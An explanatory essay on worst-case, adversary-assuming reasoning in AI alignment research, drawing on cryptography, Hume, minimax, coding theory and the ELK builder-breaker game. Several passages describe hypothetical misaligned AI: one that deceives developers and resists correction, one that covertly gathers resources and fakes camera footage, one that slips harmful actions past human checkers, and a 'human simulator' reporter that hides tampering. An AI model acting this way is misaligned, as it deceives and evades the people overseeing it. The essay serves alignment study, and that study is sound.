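# Assuming an adversary as a research method in AI alignment

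## What it means to assume an adversary without believing in one

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. Many arguments and some experiments in the field assume an adversary, an imagined opponent who tries to make a proposal fail by choosing whatever the researcher has left unspecified. If the proposal is a way of training an AI, the adversary might choose the AI that comes out of training, the inputs it later receives, or the arguments it gives its human supervisors. Researchers who work this way often don't think such an opponent exists. They assume one to make a problem tractable, regardless of how likely it is.

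Cryptographers have long done the same. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, explained their attitude in 2021 with an imagined conversation. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked whether two people can communicate privately even if an eavesdropper reads every message they send. Somebody objects that this is unrealistically pessimistic, since most messages have no eavesdropper. The cryptographer agrees but keeps the assumption, because the work is useful however many eavesdroppers there are. It either produces a method that also protects people in every milder situation or shows that people need some other way to stop strangers from reading their messages.

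In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Shannon assumed that the enemy knows which cipher the sender uses and how likely each key is, but not the key itself. This made the problem "mathematically tractable". To the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the cipher, Shannon replied that the theory can cover that case too. If the enemy can't tell which of three ciphers produced a message, the choice of cipher can be treated as part of the key. Shannon also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because anyone who uses a system should expect the enemy to find it out eventually. The claim that it is realistic in the long run is a prediction about enemies and could be wrong, whereas the assumption makes the problem tractable whatever real enemies know.

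### Models, threats and guarantees

A model, in machine learning, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers by gradient descent, which means running the model on examples, measuring its error, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this many times. The procedure pushes the model towards a good score on the training examples, but it doesn't determine how the model gets that score, and so it doesn't determine what the model will do on inputs unlike those examples. In an alignment argument, the adversary usually gets to choose whatever training leaves undetermined.

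Researchers worry most about an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Christiano calls such an AI egregiously misaligned in *My research methodology* (2021).

How dangerous an adversary is depends on the threat model, a statement of what the adversary may choose, know and compute. *RFC 3552 additions* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) quotes at length from a 2003 guide for designers of internet protocols. In the guide's threat model, the attacker controls nearly everything that passes between two computers, but nobody has broken into the computers themselves. The second assumption is there because, according to the guide, protecting a conversation when one end is compromised is "extraordinarily difficult". Both assumptions are choices rather than findings about what attackers actually do.

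A researcher with a threat model can aim for a worst-case guarantee, a claim that holds for every case in a stated set. For example, the claim might be that a model refuses to help build a bomb whatever request of up to a thousand words it receives. An average-case guarantee is a claim about the expected result, or the share of successes, under a stated probability distribution, such as that the model refuses 99.9% of bomb requests in a random sample of last month's traffic. Neither claim is directly about the typical case, meaning what usually happens when people train and use a system in practice, because next month's traffic may differ from last month's and users may never send the cleverest thousand-word request.

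In alignment, "worst case" often has a looser sense, because nobody can list every way the world might be. Christiano looks for a training algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment, and puts the chance of finding one at 25–50%. The bar for a plausible story is low. In one story, an AI picks plans by how good the predicted camera footage looks to human judges, and it finds a plan that covertly gathers resources and uses them to show the cameras a fake scene the judges will like. Christiano thinks this kind of thing is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and doesn't know when it would happen. The story still disqualifies the algorithm under the rules of what researchers call the builder-breaker game. A comment under Christiano's essay contrasts this with a "typical-case" standard, which an algorithm meets if failure doesn't seem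 the most likely outcome after a hard search for ways it could fail.

### Reasons for supposing the worst

Shlegeris told the cryptographer's story to illustrate that people have several quite different reasons for worst-case thinking and tend to confuse them. Shlegeris admitted making this kind of mistake and noticing it only the day before writing.

Sometimes the opponent is real. Suppose ten clever people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden traps. The AI will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss, even if such actions are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, because it is searching for them. Blocking only some of its strategies achieves very little. A search without hostile intent can cause similar problems. In linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan under constraints, the best plan almost always sits at a corner of the permitted region.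 Strong optimisation of other kinds also tends to end at unusual extremes that its designers never examined.

A different reason is that most of the models that training could produce are bad. Some researchers argue that training can reach a deceptive model by more routes than a reliably honest one. If so, the developer will probably get a deceptive model, even though nothing in the process aims for one. The proportion of safe models therefore matters a great deal. If half the models that gradient descent might find were safe, the developer would have a roughly even chance of getting a safe one, whereas an adversary choosing the model would need only one bad one in a billion. Gradient descent does not choose this way, though people sometimes reason as if it did.

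Cryptographers assume an adversary because they want a general solution. A method that works under pessimistic assumptions also works under milder ones, but the reverse doesn't hold. Alignment researchers who look for "competitive" methods, which a developer can use without falling behind rivals who don't, often assume that developers won't coordinate at all, though few of them believe this. Similarly, people developing ways to train a model against its own worst behaviour may assume that they have no tools for reading the model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but make the assumption because they want an alternative to relying on them.

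Then there is the question of where effort does most good. Suppose humanity's chance of success, p, is a logistic function of the gap between alignment progress a and the difficulty of the problem d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The benefit of a little more progress is the derivative, dp/da = p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half, and falls to about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work does about 25 times as much good in a world that could go either way as in one that is nearly safe or nearly lost. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on scenarios that are worse than they expect, and someone who puts the risk above 50% should work on scenarios that are better than they expect. This means the argument supports pessimistic assumptions only for people who put the risk below 50%. It also assumes that other things are equal. If everyone already works on the evenly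 balanced worlds, a newcomer may do more good elsewhere.

Small risks can also add up. A terrorist might join the team that labels training data and poison the data. Shlegeris doesn't think this is very likely, but he guesses that there are about a hundred scenarios as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% each, it would still be nearly 10%. Finally, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested to Shlegeris that the planning fallacy is a general reason for pessimism, since people's plans tend to be too optimistic. This is a reason to be less confident overall, but it doesn't help in deciding which particular disaster to take seriously.

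### Expecting trouble and choosing to work on it

Mary Phuong, a researcher who commented on Shlegeris's draft, proposed separating reasons to believe that things will in fact go badly from reasons to focus effort on the worlds where they do. A real opponent and a space full of bad options belong to the first group, while the search for a general solution and the logistic argument belong to the second. The hundred small risks don't fit neatly into either group, since nobody expects any one of them but somebody might well expect the collection to cause trouble.

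The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* answers Phuong's second question. It argues that humanity probably survives in worlds where engineers can see problems and fix them by trial and error, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the worlds where trial and error fails. For this argument to hold, those worlds must be more than negligibly likely, but they don't have to be the ones we should expect.

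Which reason a person has in mind determines how they should answer someone who calls their scenario far-fetched. The replies below paraphrase Shlegeris's.

| Reason for supposing the worst | Reply to "that is far-fetched" | What would defeat the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimising against you | It is a strange action among all possible actions, but a powerful search favours actions like it, so expect it | Evidence that nothing is searching, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find |
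| Most available options are bad | It isn't far-fetched, because most of the options look like this | A better estimate of the distribution |
| You want a general solution | Agreed, but a solution here would probably work whatever the facts turn out to be | A demonstration that the assumption makes the problem impossible |
| You work where effort matters most | Agreed, and this is where work changes the outcome most | Evidence that the same work would do more elsewhere |
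| Many small risks add up | This one probably won't happen, and it is still worth preventing along with the rest | Evidence that such risks are few, or too expensive to prevent |

Someone who believes in a real opponent has to show that the opponent is likely. A cryptographer only assumes an adversary, and so can concede that it is unlikely without weakening the work. It is a mistake to make this concession because the scenario is only a convenient assumption, and later cite the scenario as something likely to happen.

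Researchers can check whether a claim depends on believing in an adversary by imagining they learn for certain that none exists. If they would have to drop the claim, and not only the method, it depends on that belief. A cryptographer's claim that nobody can read the messages without the key would still be true in a world without eavesdroppers, though people would have less reason to pay for encryption. But the claim that a misaligned AI will slip a harmful plan past ten human checkers depends on the AI searching for such a plan, and loses its support if the AI isn't searching.

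Christiano's camera story is a slightly harder case. The objection would still hold if nobody picks the trained model out of malice, because it requires only that training might produce such a model. Evidence that training could never produce one would remove the objection, and Christiano does discard stories that contradict known facts. A researcher can therefore keep a working assumption while knowing that its adversary is imaginary, and still revise it in light of evidence about what is possible.

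The 2013 revelations of mass surveillance showed internet engineers that the eavesdropper they had imagined was partly real. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes, Schneier and colleagues, 2015) presents a threat model of an attacker who eavesdrops indiscriminately, based on published, verified attacks. The discovery gave people a much stronger reason to encrypt ordinary traffic, though it didn't make any proof about a cipher more correct.

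### Rules written for knaves

Political theorists were using the device two centuries before Shannon. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (*Essays, Moral and Political*, 1741), Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man to be a knave who acts only from private interest. He found it odd that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact", and offered two reasons. Honour restrains people in private life, but a member of a party can count on the party's approval for whatever serves its interest. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways the majority, the whole body acts as though no member cared about the public.

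Hume thinks that most individuals are not knaves but that assemblies act much as knaves would, which makes his maxim somewhat less paradoxical. The maxim is therefore partly a prediction, which Hume says experience supports. Evidence that parties restrain their members as effectively as honour does would weaken the case for it.

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan make a purer version of the argument in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). They hold that the assumptions about behaviour that suit choosing among rules may differ from those that suit predicting what people will do under them. Their chapter *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* illustrates this with a person who hires a builder and pays a large sum in advance. The client asks about the builder's reputation, and wouldn't sign at all if fraud seemed likely. But when the lawyer draws up the contract, the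 client makes the "working hypothesis" that the builder is a rogue, because the contract exists to cover that possibility. Brennan and Buchanan add that none of this shows the contract to be worth its cost. Facts about builders matter when deciding whether to have a contract, but they hardly affect how it should be written.

Their second argument does depend on facts about people. Suppose half of all monopolists restrict output to maximise profit and the other half produce as much as a competitive market would. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output, so a full shortfall of s causes a loss of ks², where k is a constant. A monopolist with the average shortfall, s/2, would cause a loss of ks²/4. The actual average loss is twice that, ks²/2, because half the monopolists cause a loss of ks² and the other half cause none. Judging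 an institution by how people behave on average therefore understates the average harm they do.

The arithmetic supports a model more pessimistic than the average but less pessimistic than the worst case. A single type of monopolist who caused the true average loss would restrict output by about 71% of the full amount, s (s/√2). Brennan and Buchanan accept this and say only that something reasonably close to the pure profit-maximiser may be justified. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Choice*, a paper on the same research programme, argues that all the existing defences of the self-interested model fail, including the argument from increasing costs.

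Designing rules for knaves has a drawback when people are better than that. A balanced-budget rule, for example, binds far-sighted politicians as well as spendthrifts. Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better than One*, compare the possible mistakes. Rules that assume knaves are either unnecessary or somewhat inefficient if people turn out to be angels, whereas rules that assume angels do great damage if people turn out to be knaves.

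Their main complaint is that Buchanan doesn't apply the assumption consistently. Constitutional limits restrain selfish politicians, but somebody has to write and enforce those limits, and on their reading Buchanan tacitly assumes that angels do it. They think Hume is more consistent, because in his constitution only knaves check other knaves. That seems too kind to Hume. The House of Commons could have starved the Crown of money and taken all power for itself, and Hume explained that it had not done so because the Crown could win over members with offices and honours, "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house".

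## Replacing a probability with a worst case: what becomes simpler and what it costs

Suppose a developer must choose a policy before knowing the situation in which it will run. The policy, θ, could be a plan, a trained model or a method of training one. Call the situation x, and let the loss L(θ, x) be a number for how badly θ turns out in x. A developer who has a probability distribution P over situations can minimise the expected loss:

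choose θ to minimise E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from P

A developer without a distribution can name a set S of situations and minimise the largest loss anywhere in it. This is the minimax problem:

choose θ to minimise max L(θ, x), over all x in S

The "max" can be read as an adversary's choice. After the developer fixes θ, the adversary picks x from S to make it fail.

Minimizing the worst-case loss and minimizing the expected loss can lead to very different choices. Suppose policy A loses 1 in every ordinary situation and 50 in one rare situation, while policy B always loses 10. B is the minimax choice because its largest loss is 10, compared with 50 for A. A's expected loss is 1 + 49q, where q is the probability of the rare situation, so A does better on average whenever q is below about 18%. Someone with no idea of q has a reason to choose B. But for someone who knows only that q is under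 5%, A's expected loss is less than 3.5, so choosing B would increase their expected loss by more than 6.5.

### Doing without a distribution

The minimax problem contains no probability distribution P, so nobody has to defend one. *Can noise have power?* reprints an exchange in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how useful this is. Aaronson's example was a string of n bits, of which either a third or two thirds are 1s, and the task is to find out which. A method that reads the bits in a fixed order may need 2n/3 + 1 of them, or 2,001 out of 3,000, because an opponent can arrange for the first 2n/3 bits it reads to contain equal numbers of 0s and 1s. A method that reads 101 bits at random and goes with the majority errs less than one time in a thousand, whatever the string. If the string came from a known distribution, random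 choice would add nothing, since some fixed order would do at least as well as the average over orders.

Yudkowsky thought the phrase "worst case" obscured the theorists' assumption that the environment is "an adversarial superintelligence" able to read everything in your mind except the random bits. Aaronson agreed that theorists assume this but denied that anyone believes it. He said they do so because they don't presume to know which distribution the inputs will come from, and if they can solve a problem without choosing one, he asked, "Who needs the risk?" Yudkowsky answered that once you know your distribution you should work with it, and that optimising for the worst case makes little sense where nothing is hostile. Aaronson called that an enormous "once", since people who write programs normally have only a vague idea of what a typical input will be and want the program to work anyway.

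Yudkowsky is right about the two policies when the developer knows that q is under 5%, and Aaronson is right when the developer has no idea what q is. Alignment researchers are often closer to the second position, because nobody can sample the AI systems of ten years from now to see how often a training method produces a deceptive one.

Dropping the distribution still leaves a threat model to choose, because the worst case depends on what the opponent knows. A commenter on the exchange pointed out that the order of "max" and "expected value" matters. Reading 101 random bits works well if the opponent must fix the string before the random draw. But an opponent who sees the draw first can fill those 101 places with misleading bits, and the method then fails every time.

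### Easy to refute, hard to confirm

A single x in S with a loss above c refutes the claim that the loss is at most c for every x in S, and we don't need to know how often that x occurs. Claims about averages are harder to refute because one bad case barely changes an average. For example, if a model refuses 99.9% of the bomb requests in last month's traffic, we should expect about one failure per thousand requests, so finding one doesn't refute the claim. A tester would need about 3,000 refusals in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

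A worst-case claim is harder to confirm. Sampling can support the claim about last month's traffic, but no feasible amount of it can establish that a model refuses every request of up to a thousand words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^4,699 strings of exactly that length. Confirming the claim requires an argument that covers all possible requests at once. Without one, a researcher can report only that a search found no counterexamples.

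Worst-case claims are also easier to combine. If one component works on every input in a set, and another always produces outputs in that set, the first will work on anything the second produces. Average-case claims don't combine this way, because the second component may often produce inputs that were rare in the first component's tests. Even when the inputs stay ordinary, small failure rates add up across components, as Shlegeris's hundred small risks do.

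Christiano concedes in *My research methodology* that the worst case sets a much higher bar, perhaps an impossible one. But if such an algorithm exists, Christiano thinks finding it could be easier than working on the realistic problem, for three reasons. Researchers can iterate faster, since it often takes less work to think of one story of failure than to characterise how an algorithm behaves in practice. They can spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because the algorithm is supposed to work there too. And because they have considered a very wide range of failures, they may find something with a good chance of working even though they don't know what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance.

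In *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, a collection of the AI safety researcher's forum comments, Cotra describes a very crude toy case that she often uses in place of gradient descent. The developer draws programs at random from a giant barrel and rejects any that do badly in training. This leaves out nearly everything that makes real training hard to analyse, but a program can still pass for the wrong reasons. Critics object that real networks won't resemble such simple programs. Christiano replies that no alignment scheme he has seen needs a model to be complicated, so a scheme that fails on simple reasoning probably fails on complex reasoning too. That is a reasonable bet about the schemes proposed so far, though a future scheme could be an exception.

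Faster iteration and toy cases speed up research even if it never produces a usable algorithm. The claim that the finished algorithm won't depend on forecasts needs more support, because it is about the algorithm rather than the research process.

### When a worst-case solution works in every case

The usual argument for replacing a probability with a worst case is dominance. If the loss is at most c for every x in S, then the expected loss is at most c under every distribution that puts all its probability on S, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. This is correct, and it doesn't require knowing the distribution. But it solves the problem only if the real situation belongs to S, some policy keeps the loss acceptably low throughout S, and people are willing to accept that policy's drawbacks.

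Reality can fall outside S even when the proof is correct. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each throw at random breaks even on average against any strategy that doesn't know the throws in advance. A commenter in *Can noise have power?* describes two entrants in the first programming competition for the game that beat random play anyway. One worked out the state of the random number generator and played whatever would beat its next throw. The other made the tournament program split into three copies, chose a different throw in each, and shut down the copies in which it hadn't won. The theorem about random play is still true, but it doesn't cover opponents like these.

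Researchers often begin work on a worst case without knowing whether any acceptable policy exists. Cotra describes two organisations that disagreed about this. The Alignment Research Center was trying to get an AI to report what it knows even if it understands the world in a way arbitrarily alien to ours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Cotra understood it, doubted that this worst-case problem has a solution, and was encouraging a way of building AI whose thinking resembles human thinking, to make the worst case less likely. If the problem has no solution, a researcher can work on it indefinitely and produce nothing that helps with milder cases.

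The cost of the policy matters because somebody has to use it, so *My research methodology* rejects an algorithm for being uncompetitive as well as for being egregiously misaligned. Christiano notes that a theoretical argument might show only that the safe version costs more by some bounded factor. Someone would then have to measure the factor, because it matters a great deal whether it is 1.01 or 101. A developer who believes the worst case is unlikely might accept a 1% increase in cost to guard against it, but would probably not pay a hundred times as much. So even though the worst-case framing removes the probability from the research problem, someone still has to estimate it when deciding whether to use the result.

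### The "second-simplest" assumption

The comments under Shlegeris's essay include a short dispute about whether worst-case problems are simpler. Cotra wrote that the worst case is often "radically easier to think about" than realistic cases, and is in some sense the second-simplest assumption about the facts, after the best case, in which the problem never comes up. As Cotra understood it, theorems about average cases are painful to prove and are often proved long after the worst-case ones.

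Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, replied that this depends on the field. In machine learning, worst-case problems are usually impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem. If a learner has seen the labels of ten out of twenty objects, each labelled 0 or 1, the other ten labels could be any of 1,024 combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, one combination makes all ten predictions wrong, and if all combinations are equally likely, every learner gets five right on average. Learning is possible only because real labels have some regularity, and an adversary who picks the labels freely will remove it.

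A researcher can still treat one part of the environment as hostile and make statistical assumptions about the rest. Steinhardt didn't object to that, but pointed out that there are many parts to choose from, so "the worst case" isn't a single simple assumption. Steinhardt had tried the approach in a paper that made as few statistical assumptions as possible and took the worst case everywhere else. Those few assumptions turned out to be unreasonable, and the method was too brittle in practice. Steinhardt found this sort of work much harder than working with the data at hand.

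Another commenter answered that even in machine learning it depends on the goal. Good predictions in the worst case are impossible, but low regret is a sensible aim, where regret is how much more the learner loses than the best of a fixed list of alternatives. The commenter hoped that a robot that doesn't deliberately kill you is a similarly sensible aim, though nobody yet knew whether it was feasible. But low regret is achievable because the learner is allowed to do poorly when all the alternatives do, whereas an AI that kills its owner has failed even if every other available AI would have done the same.

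Another reply used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that the worst-case problem is too easy rather than too hard, because if every method is equally bad in the worst case, then every method is optimal. The response was that people want an acceptable solution, and the minimax solution will usually be unacceptably bad. That distinction settles most of the dispute. Optimising for the worst case means finding the policy with the smallest maximum loss, however large that loss is. Reaching an acceptable level in the worst case means keeping the maximum loss below a fixed limit. This is never easier than keeping the average loss below the same limit, since the average can't exceed the maximum. Of the two earlier policies, B is optimal in the worst case, with a loss of 10. If the developer can tolerate a loss of 20, B is guaranteed to be acceptable. If the developer can tolerate only 5, B is useless,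 but A is acceptable on average provided that q is below about 8%.

David Dalrymple, another participant, gave a formal reason for thinking that optimising is easier. For any given policy, the maximum depends only on the single worst situation, while an expected value depends on every situation that has any probability. This explains why a worst-case argument can fit in a paragraph, but it doesn't make the worst situation easy to find. A few thousand samples give a good estimate of a neural network's average loss on a distribution, but its largest loss may occur on an input that no sample would include. Cotra's point therefore holds best for reasoning on paper, and Steinhardt's for building a working system.

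Steinhardt also concluded that most worst-case assumptions in alignment will probably make the problem impossible. He was more optimistic that assumptions grounded in experiments would keep holding as AI advanced to human level. Anyone who relies on them continuing to hold is making the forecast that Christiano hoped to avoid.

### The same channel with noise and with an opponent

Error-correcting codes allow an exact comparison, because mathematicians have studied the same problem with random errors and with errors chosen by an adversary. A sender transmits a message as a string of bits, some of which will flip on the way, and adds redundancy so that the receiver can still recover the message. The rate of a code is the number of message bits divided by the number of bits sent, so a rate of 0.5 means sending two bits for every bit of message.

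Suppose each bit flips independently with probability p. Shannon showed in 1948 that the best achievable rate for long messages is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In a block of n bits, random flips with probability p nearly always produce one of about 2^(nH(p)) patterns. Each message needs its own set of roughly that many received strings, and there are only 2^n strings in total, so the best rate is about 1 − H(p). For p = 0.11, H(p) is almost exactly 0.50, so the best rate is also about 0.50.

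Now suppose an adversary who knows the code and sees the transmitted string chooses which 11% of the bits to flip. In blocks of 1,000 bits, the adversary can flip up to 110. If two of the code's strings differ in 200 places, the adversary can flip 100 of those places, which leaves a string equally far from both, so the receiver can't tell which one the sender sent. Random noise would flip only about 22 of the 200 places, and would practically never flip 100. To defeat the adversary, any two strings in the code must differ in more than 22% of their positions, twice the share that the adversary can flip.

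The Gilbert–Varshamov bound gives a minimum for how many such strings can always be found. The procedure behind it picks any string, crosses out everything within 22% of it, picks another from what remains, and continues until nothing is left. Each choice crosses out at most about 2^(nH(0.22)) strings, so the procedure yields at least about 2^(n(1 − H(0.22))) of them, a rate of 0.24. Better codes may exist, but a bound from the 1970s rules out rates above about 0.42. The guarantee against an adversary therefore lowers the rate by at least about a sixth from what is possible against noise, and by about half with the Gilbert–Varshamov codes.

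If an adversary can flip 25% of the bits, the achievable rate goes to zero as blocks get longer, whereas random flips at 25% still allow a rate of about 0.19. Against the adversary, any two strings must differ in more than half their positions, which very few strings can do. In any one position, the most pairs differ when half the strings have a 0 there and half have a 1, and even then only slightly more than half of all pairs differ. For blocks of 1,000 bits, this allows at most 501 strings, enough for just under 9 bits of message.

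Someone who studied only the hostile version would conclude that a channel with 25% errors is useless, which is badly wrong for ordinary noise. The impossibility also applies only to unique decoding, where the receiver must name the one correct message. If the receiver may instead return a short list that contains the correct message, codes exist even against the adversary with rates as close as one likes to 0.50 at 11% errors and 0.19 at 25%, the same limits as for random noise.

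The guarantee also covers less ordinary noise than one might expect. In a block of 1,000 bits with an 11% chance of flipping each, the number of flips averages 110, and nearly half of all blocks have more than that. A code guaranteed to correct any 110 flips might fail on those blocks, though in practice it would usually correct them. If the designer picks a code of rate 0.24 at random from a standard family, and the receiver chooses the nearest string in the code, the code will almost certainly handle random flips at rates up to nearly 22% in long blocks. That is about twice the 11% that such a code can correct in the worst case.

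### Prediction with no assumption about the data

Regret is the strongest example in favour of assuming the worst case. Each day a forecaster hears from N experts and follows one of them. Following an expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how wrong the expert was, and the forecaster learns every expert's loss afterwards. An opponent may set the losses however they like, but must do so before seeing which expert the forecaster has picked that day.

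A method called Hedge gives each expert a weight of e^(−η × total cost so far), where η is a small number called the learning rate, and picks an expert with probability proportional to weight. The proof follows the sum of the weights, which starts at N. If the forecaster's expected cost on some day is ℓ, the sum shrinks that day to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times what it was. After T days it is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8), where L is the forecaster's total expected cost. But the sum can't be smaller than the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηL*), where L* is that expert's total cost. Putting these together gives

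L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left side is the regret. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and their sum is √(T ln N / 2). With 10 experts and 10,000 days, η is about 0.043, each term is about 54, and the regret is at most about 107. The forecaster therefore loses on average at most about 0.01 a day more than the best expert. The proof does not depend on any assumption about where the data came from.

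The bound only limits how much worse the forecaster does than the best expert. If the best expert is wrong on 4,950 days out of 10,000, the forecaster may be wrong on 5,057, which is worse than tossing a coin. The method also does badly on some ordinary data. Suppose one expert is always right for the first 5,000 days and always wrong afterwards, another is wrong for the first 5,000 and right afterwards, and nobody else does better than these two. Each of the two makes 5,000 mistakes. A forecaster who noticed the change and switched would make very few. Hedge makes about 5,000, because the first expert's overall record stays better than the second's until the last day.

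No other fixed η would help. On each day the sum of the weights shrinks to no less than e^(−ηℓ) times what it was, and it ends no higher than N × e^(−ηL*). So L is at least L*, and this forecaster never beats the best single expert. *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (2021) proves a slightly weaker limit for a common version of Hedge whose learning rate falls over time. Even on the most favourable data, this version can't beat the best expert by more than an amount of order √(T log N), the same order as its worst-case regret. Methods that do well when the best expert changes can't be subject to this limit. A forecaster who expects change should therefore compare themselves with *sequences* of experts, and that choice is an assumption about the data, even though the bound itself requires none.

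### Worst cases that occur and worst cases that don't

A worst-case theorem gives no information about how often the worst case occurs. Quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list, picks one item as a pivot, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and sorts each part in the same way. On a million items in random order, it needs about 25 million comparisons. If it always uses the first item as the pivot and the list is already in order, every split is as uneven as possible and it needs about 500 billion. People often run sorting programs on lists that are already in order, so this worst case is common, and programmers avoid it by choosing the pivot at random.

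A commenter in *Can noise have power?* generalised from this, arguing that bad inputs tend to have structure and so do real inputs. Suppose an input is more probable the shorter the program that generates it. The worst input for an algorithm has a short description, "the worst input of length n for this algorithm", so its probability falls only in proportion to 1/n as inputs get longer. Under this distribution, average and worst-case running times differ by at most a polynomial factor. We can conclude little about any particular program from this, because the worst input's probability also shrinks exponentially with the length of the algorithm's code, by a factor of about 10^−301 for code of 1,000 bits. Sorted lists are a problem for quicksort because people make them, and we know that from experience rather than from this argument.

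Comparing algorithms by worst-case running time alone can lead to the wrong choice. For example, the simplex method for linear programming moves from one corner of the permitted region to a neighbouring one, improving the plan at each step until it reaches the best. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which a standard version of the method visits all 2^n corners. With 50 variables, a computer checking a million corners a second would need about 36 years. Yet people had been using the method successfully since the 1940s, and it typically took only a few times as many steps as there were constraints. The ellipsoid method, which came later, has a far better worst-case guarantee but is much slower in practice.

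Average-case analysis gave only a partial explanation. In the early 1980s mathematicians proved that the simplex method is fast on average for certain random problems, but the problems that companies and governments solve don't look random. Aaronson's complaint applies here: the proofs needed a distribution, and nobody could justify the one they used. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng found a way between the two approaches in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* (2004). An adversary picks the problem, and then chance slightly disturbs every number in it. The quantity of interest is the largest expected running time:

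max over x of E[time(x + σg)]

Here x is the adversary's problem, g is random noise from a bell curve, and σ sets the size of the disturbance. When σ is zero, this is the ordinary worst case, and as σ grows, the adversary's choice matters less. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of the simplex method, this quantity grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/σ. Small random changes to the numbers in a slow problem almost always make it quick to solve.

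Since measured quantities such as prices and capacities usually contain some error, this is a much better account of practice than either of the earlier ones. But the theorem assumes noise in every number, and many real linear programs are full of exact zeros that contain no measurement error, for instance because a factory doesn't use a certain material. The theorem therefore explains the method's speed on problems close to the real ones rather than on the real ones.

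## The builder-breaker game

Nobody can list the options of an adversary who chooses how a future AI turns out, as one can for an adversary who may flip any 11% of the bits in a message. Alignment researchers therefore describe bad cases in words and argue about which ones count. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) organise this argument as a game in which a builder proposes a way of training an AI and a breaker describes a conceivable case where the result is clearly bad. One person can play both roles, and Christiano's research consists mostly of switching between them.

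*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the rules while working on how to train an AI to tell people what it knows even when nobody can check the answer, a problem usually called ELK. Its example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI runs the machinery because many useful sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. As in Christiano's camera story, the AI then searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly.

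Some of those actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or feed a false picture to the camera, and the video looks just as good. Extra cameras might help for a while, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a solution that doesn't rely on adding more and more sensors to guard against the system meant to protect the diamond. It argues that the tampering must be represented somewhere in the predictor's calculations, since otherwise the predictor couldn't predict what the camera would show afterwards. It therefore proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The builder has to find a way to train the reporter to answer honestly.

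### The rules

A round goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, meaning a way the world could be in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training will produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, because it does just as well on the training data.
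5. The builder can argue that the test case is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions, or can argue that training would produce the good reporter after all.

Whoever loses the argument has to propose something new, either a test case (the breaker) or a strategy (the builder). The goal was to end up with either a strategy that works on paper and is ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and gives reason to doubt that ELK is possible.

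The breaker has to show that the AI gave a wrong answer while knowing better. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" has no definition of knowledge, so it sticks to cases that nobody would dispute. The question must be about something concrete, such as where the diamond is, and the AI must understand the words well enough to predict how people use them. The clearest sign that the AI knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. The paper leaves borderline cases of "tampering" until the clear cases are solved.

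Players leave out most details. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder gets more specific only if that fails. The authors compare this to a mathematician's informal proof, which is acceptable if somebody could fill in the steps on request. If they cannot make a vague counterexample precise, they take that as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too much.

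### Three rounds in the vault

The builder's obvious first strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, and people who can follow everything it does label what happened. The builder hopes that a reporter trained this way will also answer honestly when a stronger AI does things that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight. The predictor already has to understand the situation, so translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

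In the breaker's test case, both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram whose nodes stand for uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts depend directly on which others. Once someone has observed the values of some nodes, they can use the rules of probability to calculate how likely the values of the others are. The two nets have different nodes. A person's net may have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a separate node for what occupies each point in space.

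The builder hopes for a *direct translator*. This reporter goes through the predictor's nodes, finds which points the diamond occupies, and converts the result into the person's terms. The breaker proposes a *human simulator*, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that. People are always right about the easy cases, so both reporters get the same score in training. When a stronger AI finds a plan that fools people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The human simulator scores higher if people make any mistakes in the training labels, because it copies them.

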